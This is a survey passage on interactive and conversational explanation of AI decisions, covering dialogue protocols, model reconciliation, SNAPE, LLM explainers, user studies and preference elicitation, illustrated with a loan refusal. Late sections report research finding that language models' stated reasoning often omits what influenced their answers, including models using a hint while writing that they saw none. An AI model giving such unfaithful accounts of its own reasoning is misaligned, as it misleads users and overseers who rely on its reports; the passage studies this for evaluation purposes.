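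It is unclear how detailed a partner model has to be. In an experiment by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych, pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors in a joint task as pairs who could. But according to research that Schmid and Wrede cite, human tutors mostly know the mistakes that students commonly make, and show surprisingly little sign of working out what a particular student has misunderstood. Tutoring software that responded to each small step taught about as well as a human tutor. Reacting promptly may therefore matter more than having a detailed model of the person.

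### Whose turn it is

A joint explanation also needs some order of turns. *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) derives one from 398 real explanation dialogues, taken from journalists' interviews, chatbot logs, Reddit question-and-answer threads and Supreme Court transcripts. In this protocol, an explanation dialogue can include arguments.

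In the loan example, the applicant *begins with a question* by asking why the lender refused her. The system can explain, or it can ask a *return question* to find out what she means, such as whether she is comparing herself with people who were approved or with her neighbour. She says she means the people who were approved. The system *explains* that she scored 0 points and needed 2, and that €10,000 more income or about €6,700 less debt would have been enough. She can *affirm* that she has understood, which may end the dialogue, or ask a return question of her own, such as whether a smaller change to both would be enough. The system then *explains further* that €5,000 more income combined with about €3,300 less debt would also give her the 2 points.

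At this point she *begins an argument*. She says she paid off €8,000 last month, so she owes €12,000, not €20,000. The system can *affirm the argument*, since a debt of 1.2 gives her a score of 2 × 3 − 3 × 1.2 = 2.4 and she should get the loan. Or it can make a *counter-argument*, for example that the payment has not arrived. The argument then ends and the explanation resumes where it left off.

The protocol doesn't specify what happens to her application if the system agrees with her. The formal framework that Madumal and colleagues used allows for *commitments*, rules about when speakers become bound by what they have said, but they defined none because they could not observe commitments in their data. An applicant who contests a decision needs these rules, since winning the argument does little for her if the lender's records stay the same.

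To test the protocol, Madumal and colleagues had 14 people play the board game *Ticket to Ride* on a computer. Software predicted the opponent's plans from his moves and gaze, and a hidden human put the predictions and the reasons for them into words. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. The other five did not, because people did several things at once, such as asking a follow-up question and starting an argument without waiting for the answer. The hidden human followed the protocol, which kept half of every conversation within its rules, so the high figure is weaker evidence for the protocol than it looks.

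The test also didn't measure the players' understanding. An older model by the philosopher Douglas Walton includes an examination stage, in which the explainer checks whether the explanation has worked. Madumal and colleagues found no such stage in their dialogues and count the explainee's "I see" as the check. People often believe they have understood an explanation when they haven't, so a system that accepted "I see" as proof of understanding would stop too early for the people who most need further explanation.

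### What the explainee is allowed to change

Sokol and Flach take four conditions for an interactive explanation from research on *explanatory debugging*, in which people correct a model with the help of its explanations:

- It is *iterative*. The applicant can respond and get a new answer until she is satisfied.
- It *honours feedback*, or tells her precisely why it can't.
- It is *reversible*. She can withdraw a request that she made by mistake or only to see what would happen.
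- It is *incremental*. Each piece of feedback, however small, produces a visible change, so she can tell which answer came from which request.

Honouring feedback is the hardest of these to carry over to a loan. In an example of explanatory debugging, Todd Kulesza and colleagues built an email sorter that showed which words counted for and against a category and let users change the weights. The users were sorting their own email, so the system could apply whatever changes they made. If the loan applicant asks the lender's system to leave out income because she can't earn more, it should suggest only changes to her debt. If she says the debt figure is wrong, someone has to check the record. If she says debt counts for too much, the system has to keep the weight and explain that the lender sets it, because an explanation that gave debt a smaller weight would no longer be faithful to the decision.

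*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes Glass-Box, a system that answers spoken or typed questions about credit decisions. Users can ask "Why?" to get the shortest counterfactual, "Why despite?" to get one that leaves a certain feature unchanged, or "Why given?" to get one that changes that feature. They can also ask "What if?" and propose a change to learn what the model would decide. The answers are faithful because the model is a decision tree and Glass-Box reads its counterfactuals directly from it.

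Asking "Why?" again produces another counterfactual, until none are left. Because the applicant can keep asking, this partly addresses the worry that a bank will mention only the counterfactual it finds convenient. But Sokol and Flach warn that unrestricted questioning can also help people copy or game the model, which gives a bank a reason to limit the questions. Glass-Box can also check a decision for fairness by looking for a counterfactual that changes a protected feature such as gender, but this would not catch a postcode that acts as a proxy for one.

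Sokol and Flach stress that many interactive tools let the user choose between charts but not change the explanation itself. Glass-Box lets her change it, and needs no partner model because she directs the explanation. Asking "Why despite?" is also a simple way for her to express an outcome preference, although she can only rule a change out and can't say that she would mind it twice as much as another. But she has to know what to ask, and if she doesn't, the system needs some estimate of what she believes.

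### Correcting the explainee's picture of the model

One way to use such an estimate comes from research on planning, where the decision is a sequence of actions, such as a robot's route. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) criticised systems that justify a plan only in terms of the system's own model, and called this kind of explanation a soliloquy. A plan usually puzzles people because they understand the situation differently from the system. The system should therefore find the differences and correct the ones that matter.

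*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives the formal definition. Call the system's model M and the person's idea of it M_h. An explanation E is an update to M_h such that

the best plan in M is also the best plan in M_h + E.

There are usually many such updates, so Chakraborti and colleagues look for the smallest. The idea isn't limited to plans. For a loan, E has to make the applicant's own picture of the lender's formula lead to a refusal. Suppose she has these beliefs:

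| | What she believes | The lender's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of income | 2 | 2 |
| Weight of debt | 2.5 | 3 |
| Points needed | 1 | 2 |

She calculates her score as 2 × 3 − 2.5 × 2 = 1, which she thinks is enough, so the refusal makes no sense to her. If the system tells her that debt has a weight of 3 rather than 2.5, she gets a score of 0 and sees why she failed. If it tells her instead that she needed 2 points, she also sees why, because 1 is less than 2. Either correction is a smallest explanation. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that such ties are possible and that people value equally small explanations differently, so the system needs another way to choose.

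Neither correction alone is much use to her if she wants the loan. After either one, she still has one false belief, which leads her to conclude that she is 1 point short and that €5,000 more income would be enough. With that income her real score is 2 × 3.5 − 3 × 2 = 1, and the lender refuses her again. She needs both corrections to work out that the right figure is €10,000. The smallest explanation suits someone who only wants to know the reason for this decision. If she wants to act on it, the system should correct her beliefs until she can correctly predict the results of the changes she is considering.

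The method also requires the system to know what the applicant believes. In the experiment in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), people explained routes to a teammate with a different map, and they could see the teammate's map next to the real one. A lender can't see an applicant's beliefs this way, so it would have to ask her questions or guess.

Corrections run only from the system to the person. This is right when she has the lender's formula wrong, but not when the lender has her debt wrong. It is also doubtful when she and the system disagree about what is desirable. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) points out that one could treat preferences as part of the model and reconcile them too. Suppose a system advises the nurse without savings to pay off debt, and she would rather work extra shifts. By the definition, the system could "explain"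 its advice by changing how much she minds each option. But that would be persuasion, because her preference isn't a mistake about the lender's formula.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* lets the person change the problem instead. When someone asks why the plan doesn't do something else, the system treats the question as a new constraint, plans again and compares the two plans. The nurse could ask why she shouldn't keep her debt as it is, learn that she would then need €10,000 more income, and judge for herself whether that is worse. The system doesn't have to guess her beliefs, but like Glass-Box it depends on her asking.

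### Choosing the next sentence

Model reconciliation determines what to tell the person, but treats the explanation as a single message. *SNAPE* (Robrecht and Kopp, 2023) treats the conversation as a series of decisions. Its system explains the board game Quarto one fact at a time, and after each sentence it chooses what to say next based on its estimate of what the person has understood.

SNAPE uses a *Markov decision process*, a standard way to plan actions whose results are uncertain. It consists of the possible states, the actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. In SNAPE, the state is a level of understanding *u* for every fact in the current part of the explanation. The system can introduce a new fact, or go deeper into an old one by repeating it, adding information or giving an example. At every step it loses points for each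 fact still below 0.75, and it gets 100 points once all of them are above 0.75.

The predictions depend on the complexity *c* of the fact and on two estimates about the explainee, her expertise *e* and her attentiveness *a*. A new fact starts at *u* = *e* / *c*. After that, the rules are:

| Move | New level of understanding if it works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | *u* + (1 − *u*) / *c* × (0.4 + *e*) / 2 | 0.9 × *a* |
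| Add information | *u* + (1 − *u*) / *c* × (0.6 + *e*) / 2 | 0.6 × *a* |
| Give an example | *u* + (1 − *u*) / *c* × (0.9 + *e*) / 2 | 0.4 × *a* |

Suppose SNAPE had to explain that the loan requires 2 points, a fact with a complexity of 1, to an applicant with an expertise of 0.5 and an attentiveness of 0.8. After SNAPE states the fact, *u* is 0.5. Repeating it works 72% of the time but raises *u* only to 0.725, which is not enough, so the repetition would have to succeed twice. That takes 2.8 attempts on average. An example would raise *u* to 0.85 but works only 32% of the time, so it takes 3.1 attempts. Adding information raises *u* to 0.775 and works 48% of the time, so it is the best move, at 2.1 attempts. If her expertise were 0.9, the first statement would have been enough.

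Her feedback then replaces the prediction. If she signals that she has understood, *u* becomes 0.9, and if she signals that she hasn't, *u* returns to its starting value. If she stays silent, the system keeps its prediction. At the end of each part, the system also updates its estimates of her attentiveness and expertise. The new attentiveness is the average of the old value and the share of sentences she responded to, so someone at 0.8 who responded to one sentence in five drops to 0.5. Expertise rises when she understands difficult facts and falls when she fails to understand easy ones. These updates change the probabilities in the table, so the system has to make a new plan for the next part.

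Robrecht and Kopp first tested SNAPE on simulated listeners. They gave it a wrong initial assumption about the listener, for example that a confused novice was an attentive expert. After three or four parts of the explanation, its estimates depended on the listener's responses and hardly at all on that assumption, whereas a fixed profile would have stayed wrong.

SNAPE still handles silence poorly. In one sample dialogue, the simulated expert doesn't react to a sentence about where the unused pieces go. SNAPE repeats it once, gets no reaction again, and moves on as if she had understood, though a real person might have been lost. The formulas for how well each move works are also the designers' assumptions. Oddly, attentiveness multiplies all three chances equally, so for a silent listener it changes the estimated time but not which of the three moves is quickest.

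*SNAPE-PM* (2025) replaced the simple estimates with a Bayesian network, which represents the uncertainty about each trait and how the traits affect each other. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) describes the finished version, which estimates cognitive load and cooperativeness as well as expertise and attentiveness, partly from how fast people type and how much they delete. It also assumes that examples and comparisons need more attention than repetition does, so attentiveness now affects the choice of move.

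A 2023 online study of the earlier version compared no adaptation, fixed adaptation, and adaptation that continued during the conversation. Both kinds of adaptation improved general understanding of the game, but only the continuing kind significantly improved deep understanding. This is the most direct evidence here for monitoring the person rather than relying on a fixed profile. The 2026 study of the later version had 199 participants in three groups. One group could only read, one had a system that tracked their knowledge, and one had a system that also tracked the other traits. The study found that adapted explanations led to better understanding and that the broader partner model helped. The comparison with the readers is less informative because they saw each fact once and could not ask questions, so they may have received less explanation.

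SNAPE adapts how it explains Quarto, but its designers fixed the goal. A fixed goal suits Quarto because every player has to learn the same rules. An applicant who only wants to know which debt figure the lender used would have no use for a system that kept explaining until every fact about the formula reached 0.75.

### Telling a language model to co-construct

Language models can talk about any topic without a hand-built list of facts, so one could simply ask them to monitor and scaffold. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. Three hundred people talked to it for up to 15 minutes about Quarto, black holes or the stages of sleep, and the researchers analyzed data from 277 of them. For some participants, the researchers told the model only to act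 as an explainer. For the others, they also defined monitoring and scaffolding and told it to use both.

The longer instructions made the model test participants' prior knowledge more often and ask more questions to check their understanding. Participants sent more messages (9.3 on average, against 8.2) and did more of the explaining themselves. They also rated the model as more co-constructive (4.1 out of 5, against 3.7).

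Participants did not learn more from the longer instructions. They correctly answered 74.6% of questions about the topic with the longer instructions and 75.1% with the short ones. On questions that asked them to apply what they had learned, they got 69.5% and 67.0% right, respectively. Neither difference was significant.

Fichtel and colleagues suspect that the model was better at monitoring than at scaffolding. In 14 of the conversations with the longer instructions, a participant signalled that they hadn't understood, which should ideally have led to simpler language. By a standard measure of reading difficulty, the model's next explanations became about 15% easier on sleep and 14% easier on black holes, but 38% harder on Quarto. The results varied a lot between conversations, and 14 conversations are too few to say much about any one topic. The model also tended to lecture, with replies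 averaging 12 sentences even when it was instructed to co-construct.

With the longer instructions, more people scored very well and more scored badly. Fichtel and colleagues take this as a sign that co-construction helped some people. If so, it must have harmed about as many, since the average stayed the same. They also found that participants who explained more themselves scored higher. Explaining something helps people learn it, but people who already understood the topic would also have had more to explain. The study tested objective knowledge only after the conversation, so its results can't separate these two effects.

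Newer models may scaffold better. As in the meals experiment, ratings alone would have been misleading. Both groups had a conversation, so the study can't show whether talking to a model teaches more than reading a good text.

### When the model and the user study each other

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to understanding the language model itself. In *agentic interpretability*, the model helps a person understand it over a conversation of several turns. It takes the initiative, for example by clearing up a confusion the person hasn't mentioned. To do this, it forms a mental model of what the user knows and where she is going wrong, which helps her form a better mental model of the language model.

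Kim and colleagues contrast this with *inspective* methods, which examine the model's internal parts. They hope that conversation could teach people things the model has learned but people have not. For example, they imagine a chess program that finds out what a strong player already understands, then sets puzzles that gradually teach the player a concept no human has used. They also imagine researchers changing a model's internal parts while talking to it, as neurosurgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. If the model were lying, its account might contradict what the researchers could see inside it. The paper proposes these ideas but reports no experiments.

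A conversation with a model may miss important behaviour, so Kim and colleagues recommend inspective methods for high-stakes safety work and for models that may be deceptive. Conversational explanation is also difficult to evaluate because the user's replies are part of the method. Two people with the same training will ask different things and get different explanations.

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that the interpretation a person ends up with depends on how the conversation went, which makes it hard to reproduce, to compare with another method under controlled conditions, or to trace to a cause. They add that a model's fluent account of its own reasoning may be unfaithful.

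How much it matters that each conversation takes a different path depends on what one wants to know. Researchers can test tutoring by assigning students at random and comparing their results, even though no two lessons with a good tutor are the same. The same design would show whether conversations with a model help people on average, though not which sentence made the difference. The SNAPE studies used a similar design. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of some human users, which would make studies easier to repeat, but they accept that the critical test is still how well people do on a real task. They also suggest that the model write a report at the end of each conversation, so that people have something fixed to check and discuss.

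The objection is stronger for decisions about people. Two loan applicants with identical figures could get different explanations of the same formula because one of them asked better questions. A lender can reduce this risk by having the language model take its facts from a separate program that runs the credit model. This also addresses much of the concern that an explanation may be fluent but unfaithful to the credit model.

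It does not stop the system from choosing which true statements to make. A partner model that shows what the applicant has not understood also shows which explanation she is likely to accept without objecting, and a lender might prefer that one. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare what the system told many applicants with similar figures, including what it left out, because checking each statement in her conversation would not reveal it.

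## Does conversation help people understand and judge a model's decisions?

A system that explains decisions in conversation has to turn each question into a calculation. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind. Suppose the loan officer asks it, "What if she owed €5,000 less?" A language model translates the question into a small formal language with two dozen operations, such as selecting cases, changing a feature and making a prediction. Here the operations are to select this applicant, lower her debt by 5,000 and predict. The operations also determine the explanation method, so "Why?" would have called for a feature attribution. The system then runs the operations on the credit model and puts the result into a prewritten sentence. Her new score is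 2 × 3 − 3 × 1.5 = 1.5, which is still short of 2.

The officer can then ask "And €7,000?" without mentioning the applicant or her debt. Two of the operations look up the last selection and the last calculation, so the system can work out what he means. It answers that she would get the loan, with a score of 2.1.

The prewritten sentences keep the system from inventing figures, but it can still mistranslate a user's question. The best language model that Slack and colleagues tried translated between 64% and 77% of their test questions exactly, depending on the dataset. When the translation is wrong, the system gives a correct answer to a different question. TalkToModel's answers include a description of the cases and changes they cover, so an attentive user can notice the mistake. Newer systems often let a general language model choose the method and word the answer. Their answers sound more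 natural but can go beyond what the method found.

### Looking things up and judging

Slack and colleagues gave 45 health workers and 13 machine-learning professionals ten questions about a model that predicts diabetes. Each person answered five with the conversational system TalkToModel and five with a conventional dashboard. If unanswered questions count as wrong, the health workers got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, and the professionals got 94% and 46%. The median answer took 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard.

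People could look up the answer to every question, such as whether glucose mattered more than age in the prediction for one patient. Nearly half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that took several clicks to answer. Conversation made facts about the model easier to find. But nobody had to decide whether a prediction was likely to be wrong, which is what a nurse or a loan officer needs to know.

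Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, came closer to testing judgement. They showed 120 people pictures that three image classifiers had labelled identically, along with the parts of each picture that each classifier had relied on. Participants had to pick the classifier that would do best on new pictures. Because the labels were identical, only the explanations could help them choose. Half of the participants then asked questions about an explanation in an online chat, while the others spent 15 minutes reading it alone. Everyone then retook the test.

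| Explanation method | What participants did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Asked questions | 38% | 53% |
| LIME | Read alone | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM (a heatmap) | Asked questions | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM (a heatmap) | Read alone | 81% | 79% |

Participants believed they were chatting with a program, but a human expert was typing the answers. They mostly asked about basics, such as what a deep learning model is and how the explanation method works. Zhang and colleagues had chosen pictures for which the better classifiers had more sensible explanations. The experiment is good evidence that asking follow-up questions can help people learn to read an informative explanation. It does not show whether a chatbot would teach as well, or whether the teaching would keep people from being misled by an explanation that makes a bad model look good.

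### Ten loan decisions

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested real chatbots on a decision. They asked 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw the answer of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could change their minds. One group saw only the AI's answer. The other four could also explore it using the same five explanation methods, including SHAP and counterfactuals, through different interfaces:

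- a dashboard with a tab for each method
- a rule-based chatbot, in which people chose questions from menus
- an "evaluative" version of this chatbot, which compared the AI's reasons with the three features that had mattered most to the participant
- an agent built on the language model GPT-4, which answered free-form questions

The last two columns of the table give the measures called RAIR and RSR in the discussion of reliance above.

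| Help | Accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Rightly switched to its answer | Rightly kept own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Rule-based chatbot | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Evaluative chatbot | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Language-model agent | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. All four groups with explanations agreed with the AI more often than the group without them, and all four were worse at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong. Only the rule-based chatbot significantly increased how often people switched from a wrong answer to a right one. People who saw only the AI's answer spent 22 minutes on the study on average, compared with 34 for those who used the dashboard and 62 for those who used the agent.

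The dashboard alone lowered the last column from 0.57 to 0.29, so conversation was not the main cause of the over-reliance. The agent was significantly worse than the dashboard, but the rule-based chatbot was not. That result needs some caution because the AI was wrong about only three of the ten applicants, so each person's figure in the last column rests on at most three decisions. He et al. also added the agent as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan.

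Hullman's objection to judging reliance in hindsight applies here too, since anyone who accepted all of the AI's answers would have done better than any group. The more serious problem is that people overruled the AI in the wrong cases. Those who used the agent overruled the AI in 11% of their decisions and ended up 7 points below its accuracy, so the AI was right in about 9 of every 11 cases in which they overruled it. People who saw only the AI's answer overruled it in 26% of their decisions, and it was right in about 17 of every 26 such cases, roughly as many as if they had picked the cases at random.

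Hypothesis tests showed no significant difference in understanding or trust between the dashboard and the two rule-based chatbots, so they do not support the abstract's claim that the conversational interface led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. People with the dashboard or a rule-based chatbot did find the AI more understandable and predictable than people without explanations.

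The evaluative chatbot, which He and colleagues based on Miller's proposal, did no better than the ordinary one. But everyone who used it also saw the AI's recommendation, so the result provides little evidence about what happens when a system withholds its recommendation.

### Feeling that one understands

He and colleagues suspect that the explanations created an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people overestimate how well they understand something. An applicant who hears that debt counted most against her may feel that she knows how the lender decides, yet be unable to say whether paying off €5,000 would be enough to get the loan. A fluent chatbot could strengthen this feeling because it readily answers every question.

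This is a plausible account of the results, and people who felt they understood the AI did tend to over-rely on it. But demonstrating the illusion would require comparing how well people think they understand the model with how well they actually do. The study's objective measure instead compared the features people said had influenced their own decisions with those SHAP ranked highest. The agent's users scored worst, but someone who knows the AI relied on income and thinks it should have looked at credit history would also score badly.

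The illusion makes it hard to interpret studies that measure only perceived understanding. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people SHAP charts, saliency maps and other explanations, with and without a written commentary by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The commentary raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most. The study did not test actual understanding, so this may be because they had the most to learn or because they were the least able to notice what they had not understood.

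Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, a preliminary study with 42 people. They trained a model of bicycle rentals on too little data so that it made mistakes people could spot, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind. Participants could see charts of how each feature affected the predictions. Some had a chat assistant to help them with the charts, and others had a fixed list of questions and answers. Later, without any help, they answered questions about the model and predicted rentals themselves.

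The chat group correctly answered 50% of the questions about how the model worked and 34% of those about where it went wrong, compared with 47% and 31% for the group with a help page. Neither difference was significant. Both groups' predictions were about 20 bicycles closer to the truth than the model's. The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit from chatting, and many participants made little use of either kind of help. Still, the results are a good reason to include a well-written help page as a comparison whenever someone tests a chatbot.

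### Questions that an explanation cannot answer

People can only ask about a confusion they have noticed. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine lay people about a model that decides whether to raise a credit card limit. The participants read each explanation correctly when it contained what they wanted to know. When it didn't, they seldom noticed, and they relied on assumptions to reach an answer.

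Four participants, for example, thought a feature attribution showed how to change each feature. One reasoned that features with negative contributions must be too low and should be raised. By that reasoning, the applicant in the lender's formula should borrow more, because her debt contributes −3. The mistake is obvious with debt, but not with a feature like the number of past loans. Seven participants assumed that the features in the smallest counterfactual were the most important. Others made a similar mistake with curves that show how the score changes as one feature varies, assuming the steepest curve belonged to the most important feature.

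A dashboard with all three explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes, and neither did an ordinary chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. One participant read about feature importance and still insisted on inferring it from the curve. The right explanation had answered the question but did not show the participant what was wrong with the earlier answer.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the question. If it can't, the chatbot says why, and then provides an explanation that can. For the checking, it uses a handwritten description of what each method shows, how it works and what nobody can infer from it. In an experiment, 316 people studied either an attribution or a curve for two applicants. They then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six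 of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". People got these six right at the following rates:

| Help while studying | Attribution | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| A short note | 29% | 16% |
| Chatbot that said what the explanation could not show | 50% | 34% |
| Chatbot that also supplied an explanation that could | 66% | 61% |

People who had just heard several times that an explanation could not answer their question may have become more willing to choose "cannot tell". That can't be the whole reason, because they also did better on the questions that the explanation did answer (for attributions, 80% with the full chatbot and 68% with the note). The experiment had no group with an ordinary chatbot, so the evidence that ordinary conversation is not enough comes only from the nine interviews. Participants also did not have to make any decisions. Still, correcting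 people's misunderstandings is a more promising use of conversation than answering questions more fluently, because it can help people who would not have known to ask for a correction. More than three quarters of the questions participants typed could not be answered by the explanation on their screen.

### When the model explains its own decision

In all these systems, the explanation is about a separate model, which a program can run and check. A lender could instead have a language model make the decision and then ask it why it refused the applicant. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the reply is not really an explanation. The model produces it like any other text, by predicting one word after another, without inspecting the process that led to the refusal. Sarkar calls such replies "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process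 they seem to describe. They can still be useful if the system presents them honestly. It could say that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer to help the user think critically about it.

Sarkar goes too far in calling it theoretically impossible for such a reply to reflect the process that produced the answer. A language model computes each new word partly from the internal activity that earlier words produced, so some trace of how it reached its answer is available within the same conversation. Experiments are needed to determine whether models use that trace.

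Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer for a slightly different case, both with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

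(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If an explanation raises the accuracy of predictions from 80% to 85%, it removes 25% of the errors (0.05 / 0.20). For the 18 models, this figure ranged from 11% to 37%. Each model's explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a model's account of itself is an output like any other.

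However, an explanation can help with predictions and still be unfaithful. If a model refuses applicants because of their postcodes, and people in those postcodes tend to have high debts, "her debt is too high" will predict many of its refusals. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. A reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. A lender can check a single refusal the same way, by changing one fact and asking the model to decide again. Several runs are better than one because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, a language model can give different answers and explanations for identical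 input.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer, even though it looks like better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. Researchers often test it by adding a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it, as faithful reasoning should. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed the hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites Young's 2026 evaluation of 12 models with published weights, which found them faithful between 40% and 90% of the time. Training method predicted a model's faithfulness better than its size did. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that models have used a hint while writing that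 they saw none.

The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that the written reasoning can also contain a mistake that the model has corrected internally. The reader then sees an argument that does not lead to the answer. According to earlier research summarised in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the written reasoning of models trained to reason is more faithful than that of other models but far from perfect.

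How faithful a model's written reasoning is seems to depend on the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but that on other tasks it can be "performative", with the model writing long after it has reached an answer. A model can probably decide many loan applications without written reasoning, so lenders should not assume that results from hard mathematics apply to loan decisions.

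Even if the model relies on its written reasoning, people may misread that reasoning. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took the reasoning that two models had written for school mathematics problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again to see which deletions changed it. Then they asked 80 people with university degrees to pick, from four candidates, the sentence whose deletion had changed the later one. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

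The test is harsher than it sounds, because a reader can follow the mathematics and still misjudge what shaped the model's wording. In one example, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice is a sentence in which the model says that it will go step by step. A reader might instead pick the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but the model can do without that sentence because the distance is also in the problem. Following the mathematics may be enough for someone who wants to check the answer, but it is not enough for someone who wants to know why the model wrote what it did, such as an auditor looking for the influence of a postcode.

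### Editing the reasoning

If people can read a model's reasoning before it answers, they can also correct it. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that displays a model's reasoning as a tree of topics. Users can add, change or delete parts of the tree. Hippo also pauses and prompts the user for personal details that the reasoning depends on, such as a budget. The model then writes its answer from the edited reasoning. With a tool like this, the nurse who has no savings could delete the suggestion to pay off debt and add that she can work extra shifts, correcting an assumption about her outcome preferences before it shaped the advice.

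Sixteen people tried Hippo on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money. They compared it with an interface that showed the reasoning as plain text, which they could also edit. On seven-point scales, they reported a greater sense of control with Hippo than with the text interface (5.75 vs. 4.19), more awareness of the assumptions in the reasoning (6.25 vs. 4.69) and more confidence in their own decisions (6.06 vs. 5.06). Satisfaction with the answer and caution in reading it did not differ significantly. Seven people said working on the reasoning had made them more cautious about the answer, and seven said it had made them less so.

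The dilemmas had no right answers and the study measured only ratings, so we can't tell whether the extra confidence was justified. Participants rarely changed anything unless Hippo asked them to. One said the reasoning made so much sense that there was nothing to change. A system that pauses to ask about a budget is therefore likely to learn more than one that only allows corrections.

Hippo can also make the reasoning and the answer look more closely connected than they are. It highlights the parts of the tree that correspond to each sentence of the answer, but a second language model finds these links by comparing meanings, so they show which passages agree, not which ones influenced the answer. To find out whether an edit changed the answer, Pang and colleagues would have to generate the answer again without the edit, as Levy and colleagues did with single sentences.

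## How can a system learn which explanations a person prefers?

People who tried the reasoning editor Hippo rarely corrected anything until the program prompted them. A system learning which explanations someone prefers also needs to ask, and its questions should be easy to answer. Most loan officers could choose between two explanations of a refusal, but few could say how many extra sentences they would read to avoid one technical term. In computer science, working out what someone wants from such answers is called *preference elicitation*. The methods below learn preferences about explanations. Learning preferences about actions, such as whether an applicant would rather work extra shifts or sell a car, takes different questions.

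### Learning from one choice

The system first describes each candidate explanation by a few numbers, its features. Suppose it uses the number of sentences and the number of unfamiliar terms. Explanation A has 3 sentences and 2 unfamiliar terms, or (3, 2) for short, and explanation B is (6, 0). The system gives each feature a weight for this person and computes

score = *w*₁ × sentences + *w*₂ × unfamiliar terms.

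If both weights start at −1, A scores −5 and B scores −6, so the system ranks A higher. It shows the loan officer both, and he picks B.

People don't always pick the option they like best, so the system also needs a choice model, which gives the probability of each answer. A common one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(he picks B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of A − score of B)).

With the starting weights, this probability is only 27%. The system now corrects the weights using the *perceptron update*, which takes its name from an early learning algorithm:

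new weights = old weights + step size × (features of the chosen explanation − features of the rejected one).

With a step size of 0.2, the new weights are (−1, −1) + 0.2 × (3, −2) = (−0.4, −1.4). B now scores −2.4 and A scores −4.0, so the model predicts an 83% chance that he would pick B again.

In *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces*, Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2017) built the Choice Perceptron algorithm around this update. They assume that the person's true weights never change and that the person is more likely to pick an option the higher its true score, but the choices don't have to follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Under these assumptions, the updates on average never point away from the true weights. They also prove an upper limit on the average regret, which is how far the best option on the screen falls short of the best possible one. If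 every question is informative, this limit shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

A single answer gives only a rough idea of the officer's preferences. By picking B, he showed that two unfamiliar terms bother him more than three extra sentences, so one unfamiliar term is at least 1.5 times as bad as one extra sentence. The new weights make it 3.5 times as bad, and later answers may have to correct that figure.

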